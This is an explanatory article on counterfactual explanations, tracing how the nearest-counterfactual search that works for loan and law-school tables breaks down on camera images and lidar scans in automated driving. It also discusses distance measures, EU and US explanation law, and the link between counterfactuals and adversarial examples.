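# Counterfactual Explanations for Camera and Lidar Inputs in Automated Driving

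## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what do cameras and lidar feed to a driving system?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one decision by an automated system by describing a small change to the input that would have led to a different one. Researchers developed the idea mainly for decisions about people, where the input is a short record of facts such as age and income. Automated driving systems instead use camera images and scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with reflected laser light. Asking why a car braked is much like asking why a bank refused a loan, but the same kind of answer may not be available for both.

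The standard loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the lender would have agreed if the applicant had earned £45,000. European law now gives this kind of explanation some support. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell such a customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but that just handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

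Test drivers of automated cars also have reason to ask what would have kept their car from braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which draws on TechCrunch's reading of US workplace-safety data, describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked for unexplained reasons. In at least two other incidents, the cars braked hard for no clear reason, possibly because the system wrongly perceived an obstacle. Drivers at Zoox, a competitor, described sudden stops for road debris that did not exist. The bank's form has an income field that an explanation can refer to, but the car's input when it braked was a set of images and laser measurements in which nothing was labeled "debris".

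### The definition

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …), and that it would have returned score *p*′ if *V* had instead had the values (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …) and all other variables had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision. The ideal one changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what they call the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

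The phrase comes from philosophy, where David Lewis and others analysed "if … had been" sentences by comparing the actual world with similar possible ones. Some theories of knowledge also use counterfactuals, holding that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition. If a person would stop believing *p* once *q* were false, then *q* explains her belief in *p*. Their example is someone who believes another person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The explanation is correct even though astrology is no guide to character, because it is only about the belief. Similarly, "Without the shadow on the road, the model would not have braked" can correctly explain a bad decision, which is useful to an engineer looking for faults.

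A counterfactual explanation relates a decision to facts outside the system, so people can use it without following the millions of variables inside a modern network. The explanation is partial, because a counterfactual that changes the applicant's income but not her age does not show that age played no role. For this reason Wachter and colleagues often prefer several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change, to a single closest one. They also leave open which measure of distance makes one world "closer" than another. They can suggest a sensible default for a loan, but the choice is much harder for two street scenes.

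Driving research also uses "counterfactual" for predictions of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) starts from a recorded drive and predicts the video the front camera would have filmed if the car had braked earlier or accelerated. This is useful for incident analysis and questions of liability. A counterfactual explanation instead changes the model's input and shows the model's new decision.

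### Two meanings of "nearest"

Researchers who speak of the nearest counterfactual may mean a point that a computer has constructed or a case that somebody has recorded.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) illustrates the constructed kind with a 39-year-old who earns $32,000 and whose loan application a model rejects. The model would approve the loan if she earned $8,000 more, so the counterfactual is a 39-year-old who earns $40,000, whether or not the bank has ever had such a customer. Wachter and colleagues construct their counterfactuals with an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numbers in the query, the original input, until the output changes, while keeping the distance from the query small. They call the result a synthetic data point.

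The recorded kind comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that handles new problems by looking up similar old ones, where it is called the "nearest unlike neighbour". Given a query *x* and a collection *X* of stored cases, *DisCERN* (2021) formalises it as the case *x*′ in *X* with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) among those with a different outcome. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the example of an app that predicts whether a party guest is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app predicts that an 80-kilogram man who has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A helpful stored case is a man of the same weight, also with an empty stomach, who drank six units in an hour and a half and stayed under the limit. A woman who drank six and a half units over three hours after a full meal also stayed under, but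 her case differs from his in four respects, so he learns little from it.

The "different outcome" of a stored case can be the model's prediction or a label that somebody assigned, and the two may differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) requires that the model give the stored case a different prediction. The basic version of NICE searches only among cases that the model classifies correctly, so the label and the prediction match. The What-If Tool, an interactive program that also retrieves the nearest differently classified case, searches the whole training set. In an archive of human driving, the recorded outcome is what the human driver did, so an investigator who finds a similar scene in which the driver carried on has to run the model on that scene before drawing any conclusion about the model.

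A stored case is plausible because it happened, but it is seldom sparse, meaning that it seldom differs from the query in only a few features. Keane and Smyth compared all pairs of cases with different outcomes in 20 well-known datasets, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. This figure somewhat understates how useful retrieval can be, since a query needs only one suitable case and most pairs are bound to be far apart. The count also treated any numerical difference as a difference, although the share stayed very low when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal. A generated counterfactual can be very close to the query but is not guaranteed to be plausible. Keane and Smyth mention advice to earn a million dollars or to change one's gender. In an image, a generated counterfactual may be an adversarial example, altered too slightly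 for a person to see any relevant difference.

Some methods combine the two. NICE starts from the query and copies in values from the nearest unlike neighbour until the prediction changes, so the result may not match any recorded case. DisCERN works similarly, and uses scores of each feature's importance to the prediction to help choose which values to copy.

### Attribution

Scores of that kind are themselves a form of explanation, called attribution. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The parts may be single pixels, regions of an image, lidar points, detected objects or whole sensors. A saliency map displays the scores as colours over a camera image. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe it as showing which part of an image has more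 influence on the model's prediction. They name three families of technique, which are tracing the output back through the network, fitting a simpler model around the input in question, and altering parts of the input to observe the effect. If a car brakes for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, the saliency map for that decision might show most of the street in dark blue for low influence, the rear edge of the van in yellow for moderate influence and the pedestrian in red for high influence. The map shows where the influential parts of the image are and how strong their influence is, but it doesn't show an altered scene in which the car would have driven on.

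### A camera frame and a lidar sweep as numbers

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue channels. An image 512 pixels wide and 256 high has 131,072 pixels and therefore 393,216 values. This is small for a driving camera, but researchers often shrink images to about this size before a model processes them, and it will serve as the running example. A distant pedestrian who takes up 15 by 40 pixels in this image accounts for 1,800 of the values. Each value is the brightness of one colour at one spot, so no single value means "pedestrian", and all 1,800 would change if the sun came out.

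*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore. The cars carry six colour cameras, each recording 12 frames a second at a resolution of 1600 by 900. One frame holds 4,320,000 values, about eleven times as many as the running example. Together, the six cameras produce about 26 million values per exposure and 311 million per second.

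The lidar on the same cars spins 20 times a second and sends out 32 laser beams at different vertical angles. When a surface reflects a beam, the lidar measures how far away the surface is, to within about two centimetres, and how strongly it reflects. Engineers can store the distances as a grid, with one row for each beam and one column for each horizontal direction, or convert each distance into a point with three coordinates. The nuScenes lidar produces up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most about 70,000 in each full turn, called a sweep. Each point has three coordinates and a reflection strength, so a sweep contains at most about 280,000 numbers. Unlike an image, the list of points varies in length, because a beam that meets only open sky returns nothing.

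The lidar points are also spread unevenly over the scene. In nuScenes, an object three metres from the car can have as many as 12,000 points on it, but at 80 metres the maximum is about 100. Lidar records shape and position precisely but carries much less information about what an object is. The reverse is true of cameras, which is one reason for fitting both. The nuScenes cars trigger each camera as the lidar sweeps past the centre of its view, but each camera takes only 12 pictures for every 20 sweeps, so some sweeps have no matching picture. Both sensors still record the same street, so a pedestrian removed from the images should also be removed from the lidar points.

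These counts come from a 2019 sensor set, and newer sets record far more data. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes Multimodal dataset, which has 72.5 million pixels per frame across all its cameras and a combined lidar cloud that averages more than 900,000 points. That is about eight times as many pixels as nuScenes and more than twelve times as many points.

### Object lists, end-to-end models and trajectories

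How much of this matters for an explanation depends on the driving system's internal design. The conventional design is modular. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) divide the work into four stages. Perception finds the road surface and the objects on it, localisation determines where the car is, planning chooses a route and how to behave towards other road users, and control carries out the planned motion. Between perception and planning, the sensor data are reduced to something close to a table. The human annotations in nuScenes have a similar form. Each object has a category, a few attributes such as whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting, and a box described by seven numbers (three for position, three for size, one for heading). An average annotated moment contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, so 189 numbers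 describe all their positions, sizes and headings.

| Input | How the count arises | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application in the NICE example | age and income | 2 |
| Object boxes in an average nuScenes moment | 27 boxes × 7 | 189 |
| One nuScenes lidar sweep, at most | 70,000 points × 4 | 280,000 |
| Running example image | 512 × 256 × 3 | 393,216 |
| One nuScenes camera frame | 1600 × 900 × 3 | 4,320,000 |
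| One frame from all six nuScenes cameras | 6 × 4,320,000 | 25,920,000 |

Given an object list, a counterfactual for the planner looks much like one for the loan: had the list not contained an obstacle twelve metres ahead, the car would have kept its speed. But this takes the list for granted. Wachter and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rule-based programs of early AI, which could explain that a tax cut was appropriate because inflation was high, but relied on people to decide what "high" meant. When a car stops for debris that isn't there, the test driver wants to know why perception reported an obstacle, which the planner's counterfactual doesn't explain. A counterfactual that does explain it has to be stated in terms of the camera's pixels and the lidar's points.

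An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to steering and braking, with no such list in between. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel describe the tradeoff in choosing one. In a modular system, people can trace a fault to one component, but errors in an early stage pass to later stages and accumulate. An end-to-end model learns its intermediate steps to serve the final driving task, but it is harder to explain. Some designs fall in between, with recognisable modules that engineers train together, with planning as the goal. An object list from such a model is helpful to read, but the planner may also use information that isn't in the list.

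The output differs from the loan decision too. A loan model outputs yes or no, so "a different outcome" needs no further definition. Researchers can reduce a driving model's output to the same form by asking only whether it brakes. Many end-to-end models, however, produce a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of future positions for the vehicle. A model that plans one position for every half second of the next three seconds returns six pairs of coordinates, and almost any change to the image will shift some of these twelve numbers by a few centimetres. Each shift is technically a different output, but it is too small to count as a different driving decision. Whoever asks for the explanation therefore has to define a different outcome in advance, for example as a path that stops short of the crossing or one that ends at least two metres from the original. Changing that threshold from two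 metres to one may well change which scene is the nearest counterfactual.

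## Why does searching for the nearest counterfactual work for decisions made from a table?

Finding a counterfactual for a row of a table takes almost the same calculation as training the model. During training, an optimiser (a program that lowers a number by repeated small adjustments) changes the model's weights until the model's outputs match the labels of stored cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed and use the optimiser to change the input instead. They report that any optimiser that can train the model seems to work about equally well, and they use a common one called Adam.

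### The objective

The optimiser looks for the candidate that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the query, *x*′ is the candidate counterfactual, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the candidate and *y*′ is the target output. The squared gap between *f*(*x*′) and *y*′ is zero only if the candidate gets exactly the target output. The distance *d* is zero only at the query itself, which has the wrong output. So no candidate can make both terms zero, and the weight *λ* sets the trade-off between a better output and a smaller distance.

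The loan example, with invented numbers, shows what *λ* does. Suppose the lender's model gives the applicant, who earns £30,000, a score of 0.35. Each further £1,000 of income adds 0.01, and the lender approves loans at scores of 0.50 or higher. A £10,000 change in income counts as a distance of 1.

| *λ* | Income that gives the smallest sum | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £30,000 | 0.35 |
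| 100 | £40,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | £44,500 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | £44,950 | 0.4995 |

With *λ* at 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best candidate is the query itself. At higher values, the output approaches £45,000 without quite reaching it, because closing the last few pounds of the gap always adds more distance than it removes in penalty. Wachter and colleagues' formal statement maximises over *λ*, which makes the penalty for any remaining gap infinite. In practice, they solve the problem, raise *λ* and solve it again until the output is close enough to the target. Starting with a very large *λ* would make distance almost irrelevant, so the optimiser could stop at any combination of features that meets the target, however far it is from the query.

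In most models, unlike this one, the output can both rise and fall as an input grows, so the optimiser may stop at a candidate that no small step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result. They add that the other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

### Measuring the distance

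An income in pounds and an age in years have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale for each column. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features *k* and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. To calculate it, one finds the median of the column, measures how far each entry lies from that median, and takes the median of those differences. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £500,000, the median is £30,000 and the median absolute deviation is £10,000. The standard deviation, a more usual measure of spread, would be about £189,000, almost entirely because of one rich customer. Dividing by it would make a £15,000 raise look trivial.

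The scaling lets a feature that varies a lot among real people also vary a lot in the counterfactual. The plain sum of absolute differences, called the L1 or Manhattan distance, tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. If the distance squared each difference, changing one feature by two units would add 4 to the distance, while changing two features by one unit each would add only 2, so the search would spread small changes over many columns. Under L1 both options add 2, so the distance is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that moves the output most per unit of distance.

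### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show how much the distance matters. Its inputs are the student's earlier grade average, score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Even with only these three inputs, the network has 941 weights. Fairness researchers use this dataset because models trained on it show bias against black students. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues ask what would have to change for the network to predict the average score, 0.

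The table gives the answers for two of them, each listed as grade average, exam score and race. The network predicts 0.17, slightly above average, for student 1 and −0.77 for student 3.

| Distance | Treatment of race | Student 1 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 |
| Squared, unscaled | any number | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 |
| Squared, unscaled | 0 or 1 only | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
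| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | any number | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 0 or 1 only | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | any number | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 0 or 1 only | 3.1, 34.0, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The optimiser treats every column as continuous, so it gives student 1 a race of 0.3, which means nothing. Limiting the column to between 0 and 1 would remove the −0.3 but not the 0.3. Wachter and colleagues instead run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keep the nearer result.

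That corrects the race column but reveals a problem with the distance. With race fixed and no scaling, student 1's grade average drops from 3.1 to 1.5, and another student's falls to −1.6, which is impossible. This happens because grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores. Using the rounded figures, cutting student 1's grade average by 1.6 and the exam score by 0.6 gives a squared distance of 1.6² + 0.6² = 2.92, whereas cutting the exam score alone by five points would give 25. Scaling by the standard deviation makes the search change mainly the exam score. The L1 version leaves the grade average unchanged, so student 1's explanation is simply that the prediction would have been average with an exam score of 34.0.

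The network is the same in every row, so the differences between the explanations come entirely from how the researchers measured distance and handled race. When race must be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals under all three distances change both black students' race to white and leave the three white students' race unchanged. This is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race.

### What makes a table suitable

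In the law-school example, the two continuous columns gave sensible answers once they were on a common scale. The discrete column caused the trouble, because no series of small steps leads from one racial category to another. So the difference between a table's separate facts and a photograph's continuous shades probably doesn't explain why the search works on tables. Running the search twice, once for each value, handles a single two-valued column, but trying every combination of ten yes/no columns would take 1,024 runs. The formula also fails when more than half of the records share the same value in a column, because it divides by the column's median absolute deviation, which is then zero.

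Pixel brightness is continuous in the sense the optimiser requires. Wachter and colleagues list it with height and weight as examples of continuous variables, but they also warn against relying on counterfactuals to explain images for now.

Searching for the nearest counterfactual works for tables mostly because people can use the answer. The law-school network has only three inputs, and a second example, which predicts the risk of diabetes, has eight. Wachter and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that human working memory holds about seven items, so a person can easily take in the one or two entries that changed. Because the columns have names, a program can turn a changed entry into a sentence. Each column also has a meaning on its own. An exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 is a recognisable difference between two students, whatever the other columns contain. After scaling, a step in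 one column is roughly comparable to a step in another, and a simple cap can keep each value within the range found in the training data, as in the diabetes example.

A table-based decision also tends to have a clear boundary, or at least an output with an easily named target. The lender has an approval threshold. The diabetes model returns a risk between 0 and 1, and Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring it to 0.5. The law-school network has no pass mark, so they had to choose a target, but a single number, the average, was enough.

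### What an applicant can do with the answer

Wachter and colleagues say that a person may want an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better one in future. The applicant who earns £30,000 can use the £45,000 figure for all three. She learns that her income counted and how far it fell short. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she has grounds to object without searching the rest of the lender's data on her, which could run to tens of thousands of entries. If the record is right, she can judge whether an expected pay rise makes it worth applying again. The figure is only reliable while the lender keeps the same model, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

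An engineer investigating an unnecessary stop by an automated car shares the first aim, and perhaps the second if liability is in dispute. The third has no direct equivalent, because the engineer would change the model rather than the street.

There is some experimental evidence that people learn from nearest counterfactuals when the inputs form a short table. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people play an online game in which they fed a group of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The group grew or shrank depending on how good the meal was, but players weren't told what made a meal good. After every second round, they saw a choice that would have given a better result. One group of players saw the nearest counterfactual, and the other saw only counterfactuals that occurred in the model's training data,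 which the researchers treated as more plausible.

Among the 74 people whose data Kuhl and colleagues analysed, the players who saw the nearest counterfactuals had significantly larger groups of aliens in the last two of the twelve rounds, although the researchers had expected the training-data group to do better. The two groups didn't differ in how useful they said the feedback was, or in how well they could name the plants that mattered. The task was artificial, and its inputs favoured constructed counterfactuals. Any combination of leaves is a possible meal, so restricting the counterfactuals to training data could hardly make them more realistic, and it moved them further from what the player had just tried.

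### What EU law now asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, they can ask for human intervention and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this phrase required only a general overview of the system, and that the law contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The only passage that mentions such an explanation is in the regulation's non-binding preamble. They recommended that companies offer counterfactuals beyond their legal duty.

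The Austrian phone-contract case has moved the law closer to their recommendation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit-assessment company had told the customer little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice instead required the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

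A counterfactual fits this standard well, but the Court did not require one, so a company may be able to comply in another way. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling within two weeks. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports a later ruling that a company may refuse an access request made only to obtain compensation.

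US credit law requires a less precise explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that a lender that turns someone down has to give the main reasons, usually no more than four. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how long would have been enough. Both the European and the American rules cover decisions about people based on data about them, so neither would normally require anyone to explain why a car braked.

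### Objections that hold even for tables

A counterfactual changes some columns and holds the rest constant, but in real life columns often change together. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays in her job until she gets a raise, both values go up, so she needs a smaller raise than the explanation stated.

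A causal constraint would address this by making the search change linked columns together, for example by setting length of employment to zero whenever the extra income comes from a new job. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify all such links in advance. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to a layperson. They also point out that errors in a person's record can reasonably be treated as independent. If a clerk mistypes an income, no other column changes. Someone contesting a decision can therefore fairly assume that everything else stays constant, but that assumption works poorly for planning a new application.

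A counterfactual can also serve one aim but not another when it requires a change that nobody can make. Telling student 3 to be white is useless as advice but valuable as evidence for a complaint. Other researchers have proposed "actionable" explanations, which leave out impossible changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around the easiest changes can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race and mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

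Even possible changes are easier for some people than for others, and scaling by the spread of the data doesn't account for this. In one lender's data, an extra year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's, to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations, although neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to stay another year or get a raise. In some methods, the applicant specifies which changes she could make, but she may not be able to list everything that matters.

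There may also be several nearest counterfactuals. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no inputs. The model outputs 1 if the third input is yes, or if the first and second are both yes, and 0 otherwise. For the query yes, no, no, the output is 0. Changing just the second or just the third input to yes makes the output 1. Both counterfactuals differ from the query in one input, so they are equally near. A search that returns one of them gives a true explanation, but the choice is arbitrary.

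Ignatiev and colleagues argue that an explanation in David Lewis's sense has to cover all the nearest cases, which here means "if the second or the third input had been yes". For larger models the list can become exponentially long or even infinite, so they propose a shorter kind of explanation that names a change and the inputs that have to keep their values. In the example, changing the second input guarantees an output of 1 as long as the first stays at yes, whatever the third is. Changing the third guarantees it whatever the other two are. They report that such explanations are practical to compute for several common types of model. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant who hears only about income and debt may not know that she should avoid changing jobs, and naming the inputs that have to stay the same would help with this too.

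The boundary can also be less clear than the loan example suggests. Lenders often set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to approve a loan, and the changes that would get an applicant a high-interest loan may not bring her closer to a low-interest one. Whoever computes the counterfactual has to choose which offer counts as the desired outcome, and a lender might choose the most profitable one. A change can also go too far. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to favour people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could lose that advantage.

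The most common reply to several of these objections is to give people more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues already recommended this, and later methods such as DiCE, which researchers have since applied to lidar, search for a deliberately varied set. An applicant who sees that either a higher income or a smaller debt would be enough can choose the change that suits her life. Interactive tools also let her try out changes herself. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers from either approach would let an outsider reconstruct the model, which lenders are unlikely to allow. A company investigating its own car already has the model, so it can generate as many counterfactuals as it likes.

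## Why does the same search break down on images and lidar scans?

An engineer can run the nearest-counterfactual search on a camera image with most end-to-end driving models, because they give the optimiser numbers to adjust and a way to trace the effect of each adjustment. The search usually finds an image very close to the original that makes the model drive on instead of braking. But the two images look identical to a person. The pedestrian is still in the road, and the only difference is a faint pattern of noise.

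### The search is also an attack

Security researchers have used the same calculation since 2014 to fool image classifiers. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) formulate counterfactual explanation and adversarial attack as the same problem of finding the input nearest to the query for which the model gives a chosen different output. Wachter and colleagues also called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

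A linear model shows why the result can be invisible. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the score falls short of the threshold for driving on by a margin *m*. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the change that closes this gap:

*δ* = (*m* / ‖*w*‖²) × *w*

Here *w* is the list of weights and ‖*w*‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the length is 1 and all the weights are equal, then with four inputs each weight is 1/2 and each value has to move by *m*/2. With the 393,216 values of the running example image, each weight is about 1/627, so each value has to move by only about *m*/627.

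If the values run from 0 to 1 and *m* is 1, each of the four inputs moves across half its range, which is an obvious change. Each value in the image moves by only 0.0016, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. Both changes have the same effect on the score because the many tiny steps in the image add up. A file can't store a fraction of a level, but raising about 160,000 of the values by one full level would have the same effect.

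The example keeps the margin and the length of the weight vector fixed as the number of inputs grows, but real networks may not behave this way. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the main theories. One is that they arise because neural networks behave almost linearly, as in the example, but critics showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples to exist. Another is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right label but that people don't use.

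Counterfactual search and adversarial attacks share an objective on tables too, so that objective can't fully explain why the search breaks down on images and lidar scans. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, for a linear model and suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues makes exactly the same change as two adversarial attacks. They then compared the methods on datasets about people's incomes and about defendants seeking bail, using Euclidean distance rather than the scaled L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. With neural networks, the average rank correlation between the counterfactual changes and the attacks' changes was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. Even so, a person can understand a change to someone's working hours or criminal history, whichever method produced it.

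The result of the search also depends on the model. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) reports that attacks on ordinary image classifiers produce imperceptible noise, while attacks on classifiers built to resist them produce visible, meaningful changes. An engineer could therefore get better counterfactuals by making the driving model more robust, but this tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. It also replaces the model the engineer needs to explain, such as the one that was driving when the car stopped unnecessarily.

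### Whether an adversarial example can explain anything

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for treating adversarial examples differently from useful counterfactuals. Standard attacks use distances that favour small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They therefore warned that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the query, and so advised against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers had learned to characterise such data.

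Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. Such a change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it explains nothing. Other researchers printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the networks, so these images can occur in the real world, for example if someone puts one on a street sign.

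Browne and Swift argue that an explanation must refer to inputs that mean something to the person who receives it. A list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of incomes and ages, but the redness of one pixel is no reason for calling something a building. They suggest that explanations could instead refer to units inside the network, if those units had clear meanings. For example, a network might classify an image as a building because a unit that responds to hubcaps was only weakly active, and would have classified it as a car if that unit had been more active. But some units have no clear meaning, such as one researchers had found that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

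Freiesleben argues instead that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. He imagines a classifier that is always right. A counterfactual to a handwritten 3 might then be a 9 that looks much like the 3, and it can't be an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. Freiesleben also doubts that the two differ in whether the model's inputs are meaningful. A loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has is attacking the model through an input that everyone understands.

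By this test, an altered image that makes the model drive on is a counterfactual if the pedestrian has been removed, because driving on is then correct, and an adversarial example if the pedestrian is still there. But the test requires a correct answer to compare with, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none. For example, experienced drivers could easily disagree about whether a car should slow down for someone standing near the kerb.

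*Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben by treating imperceptibility, rather than misclassification, as the defining feature of an adversarial example. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that adversarial examples are not defined by being unrealistic, since researchers have also found realistic ones. But they argue that a better measure of distance can separate adversarial examples from useful counterfactuals.

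Whichever definition is right, the noise pattern correctly solves the problem the optimiser was given. The model's output does depend on those values, which an engineer testing the car's resistance to attack would want to know. But the pattern doesn't explain what about the street made the car brake.

Freiesleben also offers a reason why the search so often ends in a mistake on images. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and images with different labels lie far apart in it. The model still assigns one of its few outputs to every grid in between. A search for a nearby grid with a different output will therefore probably stop in a region the training images don't cover, where the model's output is unreliable.

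### Distances between pictures

The choice of distance already mattered in the law-school example, which had only three columns. The first difficulty with hundreds of thousands of values is that distances between different inputs become nearly equal. If two images have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between them at one position has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Summed over *d* positions, the squared difference has a mean that grows in proportion to *d*, but a standard deviation that grows only in proportion to √*d*. The standard deviation of the squared distance, divided by its mean, is therefore about 1.18/√*d*.

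| Input | Values | Step per value in the linear example | Spread of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small table | 4 | *m*/2 | 59% |
| Object boxes in an average nuScenes moment | 189 | *m*/14 | 8.6% |
| One nuScenes lidar sweep, at most | 280,000 | *m*/529 | 0.22% |
| Running example image | 393,216 | *m*/627 | 0.19% |
| One nuScenes camera frame | 4,320,000 | *m*/2,078 | 0.06% |

Among 1,000 random images the size of the running example, the squared distances from a query to the nearest and farthest images would differ by only about 1%, so being the nearest would mean very little.

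These percentages overstate the problem because the pixels in real images are far from independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and Zaher and colleagues describe the common hypothesis that real images lie close to a data manifold, a space with far fewer dimensions than the pixel grid. If street scenes varied in only 100 independent ways, the spread would be about 12%. The effect also matters more for retrieving a stored frame than for constructing a counterfactual, because a constructed counterfactual starts at the query and moves only a short way from it.

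A more serious problem is that pixel distance ranks changes in the wrong order. The following table shows two distances for changes to the running example image, again with values from 0 to 1. They are calculated assuming that each lamp of a distant traffic light covers 4 by 4 pixels, that removing the pedestrian changes each of her 1,800 values by 0.3, and that moving the camera sideways by one pixel changes every value by 0.05.

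| Change to the image | Values changed | L1 distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible change from the linear example, *m* = 1 | 393,216 | 627 | 1 |
| Whole image one brightness level lighter | 393,216 | 1,542 | 6 |
| Traffic light turns from red to green | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Pedestrian disappears | 1,800 | 540 | 162 |
| Camera moves by one pixel | 393,216 | 19,661 | 983 |

Both distances rank the camera movement as the largest change, although it should not affect how anyone drives. Under the squared distance, the invisible change is by far the smallest, so a search using this distance favours it over changing the light or removing the pedestrian. The L1 distance ranks the invisible change above both of these and makes the traffic light the smallest change in the table. A search using L1 can still fail, because the optimiser is not limited to the table's five changes and can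 put the whole change into the few pixels that affect the output most. The single-pixel attacks that Browne and Swift cite suggest that it would find such a change.

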